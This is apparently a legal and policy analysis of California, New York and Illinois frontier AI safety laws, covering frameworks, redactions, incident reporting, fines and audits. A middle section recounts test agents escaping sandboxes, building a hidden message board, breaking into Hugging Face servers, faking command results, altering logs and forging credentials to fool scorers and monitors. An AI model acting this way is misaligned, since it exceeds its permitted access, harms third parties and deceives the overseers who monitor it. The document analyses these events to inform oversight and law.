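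A company can also keep its more ambitious promises in a separate document. Anthropic wrote a Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53 in December 2025 and kept its older Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary one. OpenAI has the same arrangement with its Preparedness Framework. One good reason for doing this is that a company can try stricter or more speculative commitments without risking a lawsuit if they fail. But companies are also freer to drop these voluntary policies, which they describe as going beyond the law, than the ones the law requires.

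An attorney general could argue that both of OpenAI's frameworks are binding, because SB 53's definition of a framework is broad enough to include a voluntary safety policy and OpenAI itself writes that the two "together describe OpenAI's practices". OpenAI would answer that it named one document as its framework under SB 53, and that the legislature required only one. OpenAI probably has the stronger argument, since the duty to comply appears in the same sentence as the duty to write and publish "a" framework.

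Under SB 53, a company may weaken its framework whenever it likes, as long as it publishes the new version and a reason within 30 days. Anthropic argues that the law stops companies from quietly abandoning their commitments, which is true of commitments in the framework the law requires.

SB 53's ban on false statements is broader than its duty to comply. It forbids every frontier developer, whatever its revenue, to make "materially false or misleading" claims about the catastrophic risks its models pose or how it manages them. A large developer also may not make such claims about whether it has carried out or complied with its framework. The ban applies beyond the required documents, so it should cover blog posts, interviews and testimony to a legislature. It should also cover a company's false claim that it follows its voluntary policy, because that is a statement about how it manages catastrophic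 risk.

A developer has a defence if its statement was both made in good faith and reasonable under the circumstances. Suppose a company reports that a model failed a biological weapons test, then discovers that a software fault had hidden the model's real ability. The defence should succeed if the company had checked the test in the usual way. It would fail if the company's engineers had warned that the test was broken and a manager had sincerely but carelessly ignored them.

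The ban applies to statements, so a company that says nothing about a danger has not obviously broken it, though its report may lack a required summary. The ban more plausibly covers half-truths. A company that publishes the one test its model passed and omits three that it failed could mislead readers even if every word were accurate.

A statement may also be true when a company makes it and wrong a few months later. In its card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its assessment of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after recent disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity tests. SB 53 did not require Anthropic to change its earlier cards, but repeating "very low" as its current view would have been risky.

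### What New York and Illinois add

The three acts share the ten matters, the seven facts, the four summaries, the 30-day rule and the false-statement ban. They differ in their start dates, registration and who can add to the requirements later.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framework duty starts | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2028 |
| Content of the framework | How the developer "approaches" ten matters | "In detail", how it "handles" the same ten | As in California |
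| Transparency report duty starts | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, on the act's wording |
| Format of the risk summaries | Developer's choice | Developer's choice | Machine-readable |
| Registration of large developers | None | Disclosure statement, renewed at least every two years | Disclosure statement, renewed at least every year |
| General power to add publication duties by regulation | No | Yes | No |
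| Published audit report | No | No | Yearly, from 2028 |

Because New York's law includes the words "in detail," a framework with only one sentence on outside assessors might pass in California and fail in New York. Companies are unlikely to write a separate framework for each state, so New York's stricter wording may shape the version that everyone reads.

The New York State Senate bill places the new office that runs the act inside the Department of Financial Services, the state's financial regulator. A large frontier developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state until it has filed a disclosure statement there. The statement gives the company's names and addresses, its contacts and its main owners, but no information about the model's risks. A privately held company must list everyone who holds a stake of 5% or more, or held one in the past five years. The companies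 also share the cost of running the scheme.

The office's power to write regulations may prove more important. It may consider further reporting or publication requirements if it finds that they would help safety and transparency. The act's examples are information after a critical safety incident, plans for sharing information, and submission of frameworks to the office. The power to "consider" requirements probably includes the power to impose them, because the preceding sentence authorises the office to adopt rules to implement the act. New York could thus specify how much detail a risk summary needs, or what counts as a substantial modification, without a new statute, while California would need one.

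Illinois's start dates have caused some confusion. Latham & Watkins' comparison chart gives 2027 for the disclosure statement and 2028 for the framework and the audit, but no separate date for transparency reports. Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* gives January 2027 as the act's start, with "many substantive compliance obligations" following in 2028. A reader of either summary could conclude that transparency reports can wait until 2028.

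The text the Illinois General Assembly enacted supports the opposite reading. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Only the framework and audit clauses take effect later, on 1 January 2028. The clause on transparency reports has no date of its own, so the general date should apply to it. But a large developer's report must summarise assessments made under its framework, and Illinois will not require a framework until 2028. A framework written for California probably counts, because the Illinois definition covers any documented protocols for managing catastrophic risk, not just those that Illinois requires.

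The Illinois act's publication requirements change little for a company that already publishes reports for California. The main new requirement is that risk summaries be machine-readable, "to facilitate verification of model claims". The act does not define "machine-readable". A structured data file would let researchers compare hundreds of results automatically, while an ordinary PDF might technically qualify but be much less useful. The annual audit will cost companies far more. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) treats it as the act's significant step beyond the other two states' laws.

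### One model from release to upgrade

Suppose a large frontier developer operates in all three states. Its framework requires extra safeguards for any model that can guide novices through at least 30% of a set of laboratory tasks related to biological weapons. The framework also counts a model as substantially modified if its score on any catastrophic risk test rises by at least five percentage points. The company releases a model on 1 March 2027, raises the biological weapons threshold from 30% to 50% on 20 April, and releases an upgrade on 1 June.

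| Date in 2027 | Event | What is due, and where |
|---|---|---|
| By 1 January | The New York and Illinois acts take effect | Framework on the company's website; disclosure statements with the New York office and the Illinois Emergency Management Agency |
| 1 March | The model scores 35% and goes on sale | Transparency report on the website, no later than the launch |
| 20 April | The company raises the threshold to 50% | Nothing yet |
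| 20 May | The 30 days run out | Revised framework and justification on the website |
| 1 June | The upgrade scores 45% and goes on sale | New transparency report on the website, no later than the launch |

One system card can serve as the March report in all three states if it contains the seven facts and the four summaries, with the summaries in a machine-readable format for Illinois. The company may redact trade secrets and certain sensitive details. It does not have to send the card to any state or wait for a reply. Since 35% is above the 30% threshold, the company must apply the framework's extra safeguards and summarise in the card what it did.

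The April change is almost certainly material, because it moves the point at which safeguards become compulsory. California and New York require the developer to publish the revised framework and its justification by 20 May. The same rule will not take effect in Illinois until the state's framework duty starts in 2028.

The upgrade scores ten points higher than the original, which counts as a substantial modification under the company's own test, so the company must publish a full new report. But the upgrade's score of 45% is below the new threshold of 50%, so the company may release a more capable model with fewer safeguards than the March version had and still meet its documentation requirements. If the reports gave only summary results, they might list the model as "above threshold" in March and "below threshold" in June, which would suggest that it had become safer. A reader would have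 to find the revised framework and compare it with the old one to see that the threshold had been raised.

If the company had released the upgrade on 10 May, it might not yet have published the new threshold. Its website would then have shown a 30% limit next to a report describing a model that scored 45% as below the limit. SB 53 does not specify whether a changed framework takes effect when the company adopts the change or when it publishes it. A report that didn't mention the new threshold could also be misleading, so the safe course is to publish the change before relying on it.

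If the score had risen by only three points, to 38%, the upgrade would have fallen short of the company's five-point test and might have needed no report. Four such upgrades in a row would take the model from 35% to 47% without a new report, unless the framework compared each version with the last one the company had reported on. SB 53 also lets the company choose which version to compare against, while New York's regulator could probably settle that with a rule.

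## What is told only to the government, and what may be redacted

In California, only a developer's framework and transparency reports are public, and the developer may redact parts of both. Developers also confidentially send the state summaries of the risks from models used in-house and reports of critical safety incidents. So the public sees least about the periods when a model may be most dangerous, before release and just after something has gone wrong. The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 was the first serious test of these rules, and California officials concluded that OpenAI had no duty to report it.

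### What a developer may black out

California lets a developer redact a published document only when necessary for one of five reasons: to protect its trade secrets, its own cybersecurity, public safety, or US national security, or to comply with another law. A developer can't redact information just because it is embarrassing or would hurt sales. For example, a company could hide the name of the pathogen used in a test, but it would have no good ground for hiding that its model did alarmingly well.

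SB 53 lets a company make any redaction necessary to protect a genuine trade secret, however much the public would gain from reading the passage. The Seoul commitments, by contrast, call for weighing commercial secrecy against the public benefit of disclosure.

The developer must describe the kind of information it removed and explain why, as far as it can without revealing the secret, and must keep the full text for five years. Suppose a developer reports in a system card that a model completed 14 of 20 laboratory tasks, but blacks out the list of tasks. A note explaining that the list would show which steps of weapon-making the model can help with would satisfy the rule. "Removed for safety reasons" might also satisfy it, since the act sets no minimum level of detail. Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1421* gives the same grounds for redaction and the same duty to explain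 for New York, and the Illinois General Assembly copied the whole rule, including the five-year retention period.

California has no routine check on redactions. Developers do not have to send the unredacted text to anyone, so the five-year retention rule mainly preserves evidence in case the attorney general investigates. From 2028, Illinois will give independent auditors access to the unredacted versions, but the company may still redact the audit report before the state receives it.

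A company can often withhold details without redacting anything, because a transparency report only has to summarise the risk assessments. A detail left out of the summary is arguably not a redaction that the company must describe or justify. The requirement to describe and justify redactions therefore affects companies that write full reports and then black out passages more than companies that write two vague paragraphs.

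The outside investigation into the Hugging Face break-in gave readers a better assurance about redactions. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) stated on the first page of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that, except where they noted it, OpenAI had redacted nothing important to their conclusions. SB 53 doesn't require a statement of this kind. The statement is also more credible from people who worked inside the company for six days than it would be from the company itself.

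### Confidential summaries of internal use

A large frontier developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its internal use of frontier models. It must do this every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that it chooses and explains to the office in writing. Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page links to the confidential portal for these summaries. Illinois has nearly the same rule, and PolicyRisk's summary of the New York act also describes quarterly confidential summaries.

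The words "any assessment" leave a gap, because a company that assesses nothing has nothing to summarise. It must carry out any assessments it promised in its framework, but it can promise very little. Arnold and Llerena (2026), two lawyers at the Institute for Law & AI, point out in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that tying a reporting duty to assessments without setting a minimum standard for them rewards companies that test less. SB 53 also does not define "internal use". Writing code with an unreleased model plainly counts, but it is less clear that testing the model does.

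Within Cal OES, only staff with a specific need to know may see the internal-use summaries. The office and the attorney general may pass incident reports and whistleblowers' reports to the Legislature, the governor, the federal government or appropriate state agencies, but the clause that allows this does not mention the summaries. Arnold and Llerena find such limits confusing, since assessments of unreleased models are perhaps the most likely source of information that matters for national security.

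Incident reports, whistleblowers' reports and internal-use summaries are exempt from California's Public Records Act, so a journalist cannot obtain them through a records request. The Legislature said it exempted them because they may contain information that could threaten public safety or hamper the response to an incident.

### Which incidents developers must report, and how fast

All three acts define a critical safety incident in the same way. It is any of the following:

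1. Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
3. A developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
4. A frontier model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. This must happen outside an evaluation designed to elicit the behaviour, and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

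Only the item on deception can apply before anyone has suffered harm. If foreign spies copied the weights of the world's most capable model, the developer would not have to report the theft until someone was hurt. SB 53's whistleblower chapter has a wider definition that also covers weight thefts that damage property, but that definition only helps determine which employees the chapter protects.

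| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| When the clock starts | The developer discovers the incident | It determines that an incident occurred, or has enough facts for a reasonable belief | It has enough facts for a reasonable belief |
| Who receives the report | Cal OES | The new office in the Department of Financial Services | The Emergency Management Agency and the attorney general |
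| Imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours, to a suitable authority such as the police | The same | The same |
| In force from | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, on the act's wording |

The event that starts the deadline matters almost as much as the number of days. Under the wording published by the New York State Senate, a reasonable belief is enough to start it, so a company cannot delay its report until it has finished investigating. California's word "discovering" leaves more room to argue that the company did not yet know what it had found. Even New York's deadline has a close parallel elsewhere in US law. Merken and Scarcella note that public companies have four business days to disclose a cybersecurity incident once they decide that it matters to investors.

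Summaries of the Illinois act disagree on when incident reporting starts, as they do for transparency reports. Shumaker's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance*, a law firm's client alert, gives 1 January 2028. But the act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and neither its section on incidents nor its clause on internal-use summaries sets a later date, so a developer that waited until 2028 would be taking a risk.

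The reports are short. California's form covers the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether internal use was involved. A developer that learns more later may amend its report but does not have to. Members of the public can also report incidents, although Cal OES is only required to review the developers' reports.

From 1 January 2027, Cal OES must also produce a yearly report for the Legislature and the governor with anonymised, aggregated information about the incidents it has reviewed. Illinois's first report is due by 1 January 2029. Because so few companies are covered, almost any useful detail could identify the developer, so these reports may be vague. California's first may also be nearly empty. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the privacy and consumer protection committee, told a hearing in August that no frontier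 company had met the reporting thresholds when SB 53 passed, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. She added that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with the law.

### What happened at Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a platform where developers share AI models and data. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives the fullest account of how OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. In July 2026, OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test in which a model must exploit a software flaw to retrieve a hidden answer. The main model involved was an internal research prototype. In updates to its first public statement, OpenAI (2026) said it had never meant to release this model.

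OpenAI had switched off the filters that stop its public models from hacking, to measure its models' full ability. It relied instead on sandboxes, isolated virtual computers with no direct internet access. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, some of which may have had no solution. Agents stuck on these tasks found flaws in an internal service that the sandboxes used to install software. They turned the service into an unauthorised message board and a route to the internet, then searched other companies' systems for ways to pass the test.

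Between 10 and 13 July the agents used exposed login credentials and previously unknown software flaws to run commands on dozens of Hugging Face servers, and obtained a limited amount of private data. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), which summarizes the outside investigation by METR and Redwood Research, reports that about 1,200 agents used the message board and 700 joined the attack. Hugging Face announced the breach on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. An OpenAI security alert went off on 19 July, and the company linked the breach to the agents on 20 July and told the public the next day.

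There had been earlier signs. Agents began leaving each other messages during training in May, and late that month an OpenAI team noticed the messages and forbidden internet access. The staff who handled a related outage on 5 July did not understand what the messages meant. They rebuilt the service, which wiped the message board, and the tests resumed. Agents had a new board running by 8 July.

### Whether OpenAI had to report it

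Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at Cal OES, told the August hearing that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report. Three of the four definitions support that answer, even assuming the models used enough computing power to count as frontier models. Nobody was injured, so the definitions covering stolen weights and loss of control don't apply. The harm was far below 50 deaths or $1 billion, so no catastrophic risk had materialised.

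That leaves deception, where every condition has to be met.

**Deceptive techniques.** Arnold and Llerena wrote in July, before the public knew whether the agents had tried to hide their actions. The August investigation found that they had, at least clumsily. In more than 96 of about 1,300 transcripts, agents had deliberately made a command appear to return a false result, and agents also altered some activity logs. Greenblatt adds that these fakes were easy-to-notice tests, and that the agents "only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans". They were mostly trying to fool the automated scorer. But the statute covers deceptive techniques regardless of motive, and a developer monitors its models through scorers and logs. According to OpenAI, agents also forged administrator credentials for one of its systems. This condition was probably met.

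**Subverting controls or monitoring.** The agents clearly got around OpenAI's controls. OpenAI could reply that they did so mainly by exploiting software flaws, and that faking results achieved little. The forged credentials are the best counterargument, because in that case the deception directly defeated a control.

One of the law's conditions is that the behaviour occurred outside an evaluation designed to elicit it. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reads this exception too widely when it states that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. OpenAI designed the test to measure hacking inside a sandbox, not to see whether agents would fake logs or attack another company. Arnold and Llerena also think that this condition was arguably met. The first messages between agents also appeared in training, not in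 an evaluation.

Arnold and Llerena consider a material increase in catastrophic risk the hardest condition to satisfy, since a breach with limited financial damage and no injuries falls far short of a mass-casualty event. OpenAI could also argue that its usual safeguards were off. In its later tests of the same tendency, ChatGPT's normal setup could reduce attempts to compromise infrastructure more than a hundredfold. But the agents had evaded their developer's control and carried out a cyberattack with no meaningful human oversight, which are two of the three kinds of conduct in the definition of catastrophic risk. That definition expressly covers development as well as deployment. OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot". The statute does not specify a baseline for measuring the increase in risk.

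Snow gave his answer sixteen days before OpenAI and the outside investigators published their detailed reports. The evidence in those reports makes the case for a duty to report stronger than he suggested, but still weak enough that a company could in good faith decline to report, and a court might well hesitate to fine it.

A mandatory report would have added little in July. California's deadline would have been 3 August, counting from the alert on 19 July, and a 72-hour deadline starting on 20 July would have ended on 23 July. OpenAI disclosed the incident publicly before both dates, in more detail than the form requires. Arnold and Llerena list details that such a form would not reveal, including how hard the sandbox was to escape, how long OpenAI took to notice, and whether it had seen similar behaviour before.

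An earlier report would have been far more useful. If the law had covered the forbidden internet access that OpenAI's team saw in late May, a 15-day deadline would have required OpenAI to report it to the state by mid-June, several weeks before the break-in.

Arnold and Llerena want reporting to depend on whether an event would change the government's understanding of the risks. Unexpected behaviour, advanced abilities in biology or hacking, and security failures would all qualify, as would stolen weights or loss of control, even if nobody is injured. They argue that a report a few lines long takes so little effort that the law can require many of them.

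The objection is that a state office could be overwhelmed by trivial reports. A Cal OES spokesperson told Mission Local that the law is not meant to cover every cybersecurity incident at an AI company. METR has found that models routinely try to cheat on its hardest tests. California's November lawsuit against OpenAI gives some idea of the numbers. It alleges that the company admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*).

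Eighty reports would be manageable, but reporting thousands of minor cheats individually might overwhelm regulators. Arnold and Llerena suggest fast reports only for the most severe events and periodic, aggregated reports for lesser ones. They also want regulators to have rule-making power so they can set the threshold between the two and revise it as models change. New York's office has general rule-making power, which Cal OES lacks. OpenAI had opposed SB 53 but asked California to strengthen it after the hack (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

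### Whether to publish more about internal use

Incident reports come after the event. An alternative is for developers to say more, routinely, about the models they run in-house. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, drew up a list in four parts:

| Subject | Examples of what a developer would disclose |
|---|---|
| Capabilities | Scores on tests of AI research skill; how in-house models differ from public ones; the share of computing they take up |
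| Usage | The tasks they do; how long they run without human direction; how much of their work on training systems a human expert reviews |
| Safety measures | Monitoring in place; attempts to fool the monitors |
| Governance | Forbidden uses; who has access; planned responses to worrying behaviour |

Their main argument is that outsiders cannot judge risks they are not told about. If a model that helps build its successor were misaligned or tampered with, it could corrupt safety research or the next model's training data, and a report on the public product would not show this. Outside scrutiny also finds faults, as when a METR researcher spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and discovered several new vulnerabilities.

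Charnock and colleagues take three arguments for secrecy seriously. Details of how a company uses its models could reveal trade secrets, such as the start of a large training run. Details of its safeguards could help attackers, or a misaligned model, get around them. If rivals learned that one developer had moved much of its computing to internal AI research, they could do the same, which would speed up the race between developers.

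SB 53 allows redactions to protect trade secrets and security but does not mention racing. A company worried about racing would have to argue that the same figures were trade secrets, which they often would be.

Charnock and colleagues propose that companies publish high-level summaries and give the sensitive details to regulators or trusted third parties. Some facts could become public after a short delay. This approach answers most of the objections to disclosure, and companies already volunteer some of the information. For example, Anthropic has said that its staff reported an average fourfold productivity gain from one model, Mythos Preview. Charnock and colleagues concede that no arrangement removes the risk to a company's reputation. That risk is hardly a reason for secrecy, since people may be right to be alarmed by the practices disclosed.

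The Hugging Face case shows why it can be hard to decide what to publish and what to tell only the government. OpenAI was monitoring the written reasoning of models in many training runs and in most internal coding work, but not in the evaluations that went wrong. It has since estimated that its current monitoring would have raised an alert more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. A list of the internal activities OpenAI monitored would have revealed the gap, but publishing it would also have shown attackers which activities were unmonitored. Such a list belongs in a confidential summary, which helps only if someone at the state office has the expertise to notice the gap and ask about it.

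Their list would also need widening to include this case. It covers models that do sensitive work such as AI research, and a prototype that is only being tested may not count.

### Sharing confidential reports between states

Expertise is scarce in state government, and each state will receive its own confidential reports. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) proposes that states exchange these reports through a secure platform that already exists for financial regulation, which would spare them the cost and delay of building one. New York is a natural place to start because its AI office is part of the state's financial regulator.

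The three states with these laws would gain least from sharing reports with each other, since the same few companies will report to all of them. The other 47 states have no reports of their own, so sharing would give their officials some warning of dangers that cross state borders. But each extra recipient raises the risk that a company's secrets will leak, and companies may write more guarded summaries if they expect dozens of offices to read them.

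Even with a secure platform, California's act may not let officials share what they receive with other states. The act allows them to send incident reports to "appropriate state agencies", which more naturally means California's own agencies than another state's. It gives no such permission for internal-use summaries, so California would probably have to amend the act before it could share those.

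## What the published reports have shown and how they are checked

Developers have published a lot about the risks of their models, but outsiders have few ways to check it. Some companies have voluntarily published hundreds of pages, including bad news about themselves, while others publish very little. The states rely on fines and on protection for employees who report dangers to keep developers honest, and Illinois will also require a yearly independent audit from 2028. The best evidence of what outside checking can achieve comes from the evaluator METR, which in 2026 saw much more of Anthropic's evidence than the public did and disagreed with part of what the company had published.

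### Transparency scores from before the laws

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) measured how much developers disclosed shortly before SB 53 took effect. It used 100 indicators, each describing something a company could publish, such as the hardware it used in training or its rules on how customers may use the model. The researchers contacted 23 companies and scored 13. Seven of these reported on their own practices, and the researchers gathered the information themselves for the other six, including Anthropic and xAI. They finalized all the scores before October 2025.

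The average score was 40.69 out of 100. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney each scored 14. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were in a middle group that averaged 36. Wan and colleagues suggest that large companies want to avoid a very low ranking but gain little from a high one.

The average was 58 in 2024. It fell partly because the 2025 edition of the index used new indicators and scored Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI for the first time. But some companies also disclosed less. AI21 Labs, for example, published the computing power used for its model in 2024 but withheld it in 2025.

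Companies that had signed the EU Code of Practice scored slightly higher than those that had not, mostly because they said more about topics such as usage policies. The difference is weak evidence that the Code works, because the Code was only a few months old and companies that were already more open may have been more likely to sign.

According to the index, training compute was among the subjects on which companies disclosed least, yet it determines whether the state laws cover a developer. The index also found that companies tended to publish the results of their risk tests, but too little about their methods for anyone else to repeat the work. SB 53 requires a summary of the results and of outsiders' involvement but does not require the methods, so a company could comply fully without making its tests repeatable.

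### How companies revise their frameworks

A framework binds a company only until the company changes it, so outsiders need to see what has changed. In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) collected the public versions of twelve developers' safety policies and compared each revision with the company's own account of it, such as a changelog or blog post. The study traced 710 commitments through twelve revisions by seven companies. Zhu counted a change as material if it altered how a commitment binds, for example by changing who must act, what triggers the duty or how firm the wording is.

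xAI published no account of its four revisions. For the other eight, Zhu found 392 material changes:

- For 140 of them (36%), the company's account identified the change and its direction.
- For 134 (34%), the account mentioned only the general class, as when a changelog says that safeguard requirements have become less prescriptive.
- For 118 (30%), the account did not mention the change at all.

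Google DeepMind removed a number from one of its thresholds, a change that a reader can miss. The threshold had applied to a model that could substantially speed up AI research, "e.g. 2x", compared with the pace of 2020 to 2024. The new version referred only to "historical rates", while the company said in its announcement that it had "sharpened" its capability levels.

Zhu found that 230 of 306 changes to existing commitments (75%) weakened the commitment, removed it or moved it to another document. Companies did not fully identify 70% of these changes, compared with 52% of the changes that strengthened a commitment. However, the 75% figure excludes 173 new commitments. Adding those to the strengthened ones gives about 250 improvements, compared with the 230 changes above, so the frameworks were not simply shrinking. None of these counts measures how important each commitment was.

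An AI model did the first round of coding and other AI models helped to check it, but no human except Zhu coded the changes independently. The models' codes differed mostly on whether a company had announced a change fully or only in general terms. The finding that companies did not mention 30% of changes is therefore more reliable than the finding that they did not fully identify 64%.

SB 53 does not seem to have helped so far. Since January 2026, a large developer that materially changes its framework must publish a justification. Companies did not fully identify 60% of the changes in the three revisions before that date and 67% in the five after it. The largest of the later revisions was to Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary document that the requirement probably does not cover, but the figure is still 67% without it (102 of 153 changes). Eight revisions are too few to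 prove that the law had no effect. However, SB 53 requires only a justification, which a company can easily write without listing what it changed.

Zhu proposes that developers list each material change and say whether it strengthens or weakens the commitment. A marked-up copy showing every deletion and insertion would serve most of the same purpose. Companies would find it hard to argue that producing one is a burden, since any word processor can do it and Anthropic has published marked-up copies for five of the seven revisions of its voluntary policy, though not for the largest revision.

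Outsiders also need the earlier versions of a framework to check what a developer says it changed. Anthropic's framework for SB 53 has a changelog describing four versions between December 2025 and July 2026, but Zhu found that the three earlier ones were no longer on the company's portal.

In an exchange described in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the policy advocate Nathan Calvin also criticized the content of that framework, saying that it is weaker than Anthropic's voluntary policy and contains no binding provisions on internal use. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended the arrangement as necessary for flexibility. SB 53 probably allows a framework to describe internal use without firm promises, so Calvin's complaint applies to the law as much as to the company.

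### California's suit against OpenAI

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over the Hugging Face break-in and similar incidents. His office had served a subpoena at the end of September and said then that it was monitoring the wider industry's compliance with California law (California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026)).

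The caption of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and public nuisance law, which covers interference with rights that a whole community shares. Both are general laws, and the suit does not openly rely on SB 53.

Bonta alleges that OpenAI assured the public it tested dangerous models under strict control, while it missed or ignored signs that agents were escaping and "failed to comply with its own internal policies". These allegations closely resemble the conduct SB 53 forbids, where a developer breaks its own framework or misleads people about catastrophic risk. Because the Unfair Competition Law covers unlawful practices, a breach of SB 53 could in principle also support a claim under that law.

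The older laws also give the state remedies beyond the fines available under SB 53. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), Bonta wants court orders that would make OpenAI stop the alleged practices, along with restitution, the surrender of profits and $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If a court counted 80 incidents once each against both defendants, the penalties would total $400,000, less than half the maximum for a single violation of SB 53. Counting each user whom OpenAI allegedly misled as a violation would produce a far larger sum. Either way, an order changing how OpenAI tests its models would probably matter more than the money.

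OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that California's suit singles out the company over a problem every major AI lab has identified (Boone 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). Pusateri pointed to OpenAI's stronger safeguards and to the detailed technical and independent reports it has published since July. The company says it has worked constructively with the attorney general's office and will continue to.

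Bonta's account of the investigation shows how much voluntary disclosure can leave out. He alleges that OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 of the more than 80 losses of control it admitted to investigators, and that it answered his subpoenas mostly with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of messages it had sent to outsiders. If a prosecutor with a subpoena has this much trouble getting information, a state office that receives a short incident form is unlikely to learn more.

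### Fines and employees who report

In California, a large frontier developer risks a fine of up to $1 million per violation if it fails to publish a required document, makes a prohibited false statement, fails to report an incident or breaks its own framework. The amount depends on how serious the violation is, and only the attorney general can sue for it. Illinois allows up to $3 million for a repeat violation.

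These fines are small for the companies concerned. A large developer has by definition more than $500 million in yearly revenue, so a $1 million fine is less than 0.2% of its revenue for the year, or under 18 hours' worth. One fine of this size would not deter a company that expected to gain several million dollars by launching a week early. Fines for several violations could add up, and a finding that a company lied about catastrophic risk would also damage its reputation with customers and investors. The fine is better at deterring careless breaches with little money at stake, such as a missing summary, than a deliberate decision to launch a profitable model too soon.

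To enforce the law, the attorney general also needs to know about a violation, which often only an employee could reveal. SB 53 therefore protects staff whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. They may report to the attorney general, a federal authority, a manager or a colleague with power to investigate. They must reasonably believe that the company has broken SB 53 or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger resulting from a catastrophic risk. The company may not punish them for reporting or use a contract to silence them. If it does, they can sue. Once they show that their report contributed to the punishment, the company has to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same without the report.

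Large developers must also run an internal channel for anonymous reports. They must send monthly updates to anyone who makes a report and quarterly updates to the company's officers and directors. From 2027, the attorney general will publish a yearly summary of employees' reports with identifying details removed.

The protection does not cover an engineer outside the safety teams who discovers a danger, though California's general whistleblower law protects any employee who reports a suspected breach of the law. The engineer is therefore least protected when reporting something dangerous but legal, and SB 53 leaves a great deal legal. The chapter also seems not to protect contractors and outside evaluators, because they are not employees, and it does not protect anyone who goes to a journalist. Employees can also report only what they recognise. OpenAI staff saw the agents' messages to each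 other before the July break-in but did not understand them.

### What an auditor can establish

Illinois will require a yearly audit that does not depend on someone inside the company deciding to speak up, though how much it adds depends on the question being examined.

| Question | What the auditor needs | How far an audit can settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Did the company run the tests its framework promises? | Test logs and internal records | Largely, if the framework is specific |
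| Do the published summaries match the results? | The complete, unredacted results | Largely |
| Would the tests reveal a dangerous ability if the model had one? | Expertise, time and access to the model | Partly |
| Is the risk of catastrophe low? | Measuring methods that do not yet exist | Only as an informed judgement |

Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, warns that talk of auditing AI companies is premature. Financial auditors can answer their main question because accountants agree on what counts as revenue, but there is no settled method for measuring whether a powerful model might try to escape human control. Companies report their models' results on alignment tests, but outsiders can hardly tell whether training made a model safer or only taught it to pass. Companies also don't make standard, structured claims that an auditor could mark true or false. Cotra,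 who was one of the outside investigators at OpenAI in August, thinks that such checks are valuable but that the underlying evidence has to be public before anyone can develop real standards from it.

Even the easier questions are hard to answer when a framework is vague, because an auditor has little to check. An auditor who reads only the current version will also treat every earlier weakening as part of the baseline, so Zhu's list of changes would help auditors as much as the public.

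Then there is the matter of access. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, ran experiments on what auditors need. They trained small neural networks to act as auditors and varied how much of a model's inner workings each one could see, how many queries it could make and how large it was. They set three tasks:

- **Bias.** The auditor had to estimate how differently a simple model treated two groups, across 1,650 models. More queries and a larger auditor helped more than seeing inside the model.
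- **Doctored answers.** The auditor had to tell whether a developer had reported a model's real answer or substituted its answer to a different input, across 1,500 models. Seeing inside the model was decisive.
- **Lies.** The auditor had to spot false replies from four language models with 24 billion to 72 billion parameters. Seeing a single internal layer was crucial. For kinds of lie that the auditor had not met in training, seeing more layers did not always help.

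The models in the first two tasks were tiny, so the exact results may not carry over to frontier models. But the experiment on doctored answers should worry anyone drafting an audit contract, because a company that limits its auditor to ordinary queries withholds the kind of access that would best reveal cheating.

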